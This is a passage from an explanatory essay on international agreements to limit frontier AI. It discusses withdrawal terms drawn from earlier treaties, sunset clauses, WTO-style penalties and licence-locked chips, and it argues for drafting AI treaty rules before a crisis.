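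### Leaving the treaty or ignoring it

None of these rules can stop the state from leaving the treaty, or from staying in and launching the system anyway. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews how earlier treaties dealt with withdrawal.

| Treaty | Notice required | What states have done |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 90 days | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many members don't recognise |
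| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Nobody has withdrawn, but members have accused one another of violations |
| New START, on US and Russian nuclear arms | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation without withdrawing |
| Paris Agreement, on climate | 1 year | The United States has withdrawn twice |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years | Japan gave notice and left |

Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal for an agreement that caps computing power. A country outside the treaty might obtain enough chips to catch up, Finke reasons, and members would need to be free to respond by the time it could build a leading data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months. Scher and colleagues would instead require a supervised withdrawal lasting 12 months.

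The imagined state has a different reason to leave. Its developer has already trained the system, so a four-month notice period only delays the launch and might not deter the state. The treaty could allow a quick exit but keep the certifier's refusals in force for systems it had already examined. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons offers a partial precedent, since a state that gives notice during an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends.

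Finke also proposes that the whole agreement end after five years unless the parties accept new conditions or extend it for two more years. This could make governments more willing to join, but if the certifier refused to certify a state's system in the fourth year, that state could let the treaty run out.

The state needs to face a penalty for defiance without another long negotiation. Rost notes that in nuclear inspections, the finding that Iran was in breach came years after the violations, and that permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto action against their allies. The WTO avoids a veto on penalties as well as on rulings because it approves retaliation unless every member present objects, according to Japan's trade ministry, METI. The SUFE Academic Newsletter's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US* reports one such approval, in a dispute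 over olives. An AI treaty could authorise penalties in the same way, though each member would still have to be willing to impose them.

Gomes suggests suspending a violator's certification, then cutting off its access to computing power that treaty members share, and finally restricting exports to it. Gomes also discusses chips that would slow down or stop without a fresh licence, though several parties would have to authorise any shutdown. Such chips could make it physically difficult to defy the treaty, but older chips would keep working for years, and a state with its own chip factories could avoid both the licence requirement and the export restrictions.

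If the leading state ignored a certifier's refusal, its greatest loss might be the treaty's restraint on its rival. The rival would have little reason to accept a refusal itself, and both would be racing again without inspections. That prospect should deter a state that fears its rival's next system more than it values its own, but not one that expects its new system to put it permanently ahead.

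### Writing the rules before a crisis

Few governments would accept all these limits today. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, argues that agreement may become possible only after an AI disaster, and that states should draft treaties before then. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in cooling. American officials had a full draft ready years before other governments were willing to agree.

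Early drafting would probably help most with rules like those on abstentions and vacancies. Hurried negotiators could easily skip these rules, which look minor until a powerful state exploits their absence. A state may also accept a strict rule more readily while it doesn't know whose system the certifier will refuse first than after a disaster, when everyone will know which country's developer was responsible.

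Wilkinson and colleagues compare three crises and conclude that the 2008 crisis produced lasting financial rules because it hurt all the major powers, its causes were reasonably clear, and capable institutions already existed. COVID-19 was just as urgent, but governments argued about its origin, blamed one another and competed for vaccines. Three cases can't establish which conditions matter most, and a draft prepared for one kind of disaster may not fit another. An AI disaster traced to a single country's developer could easily lead to similar disputes, with the country whose signature mattered most denying responsibility.
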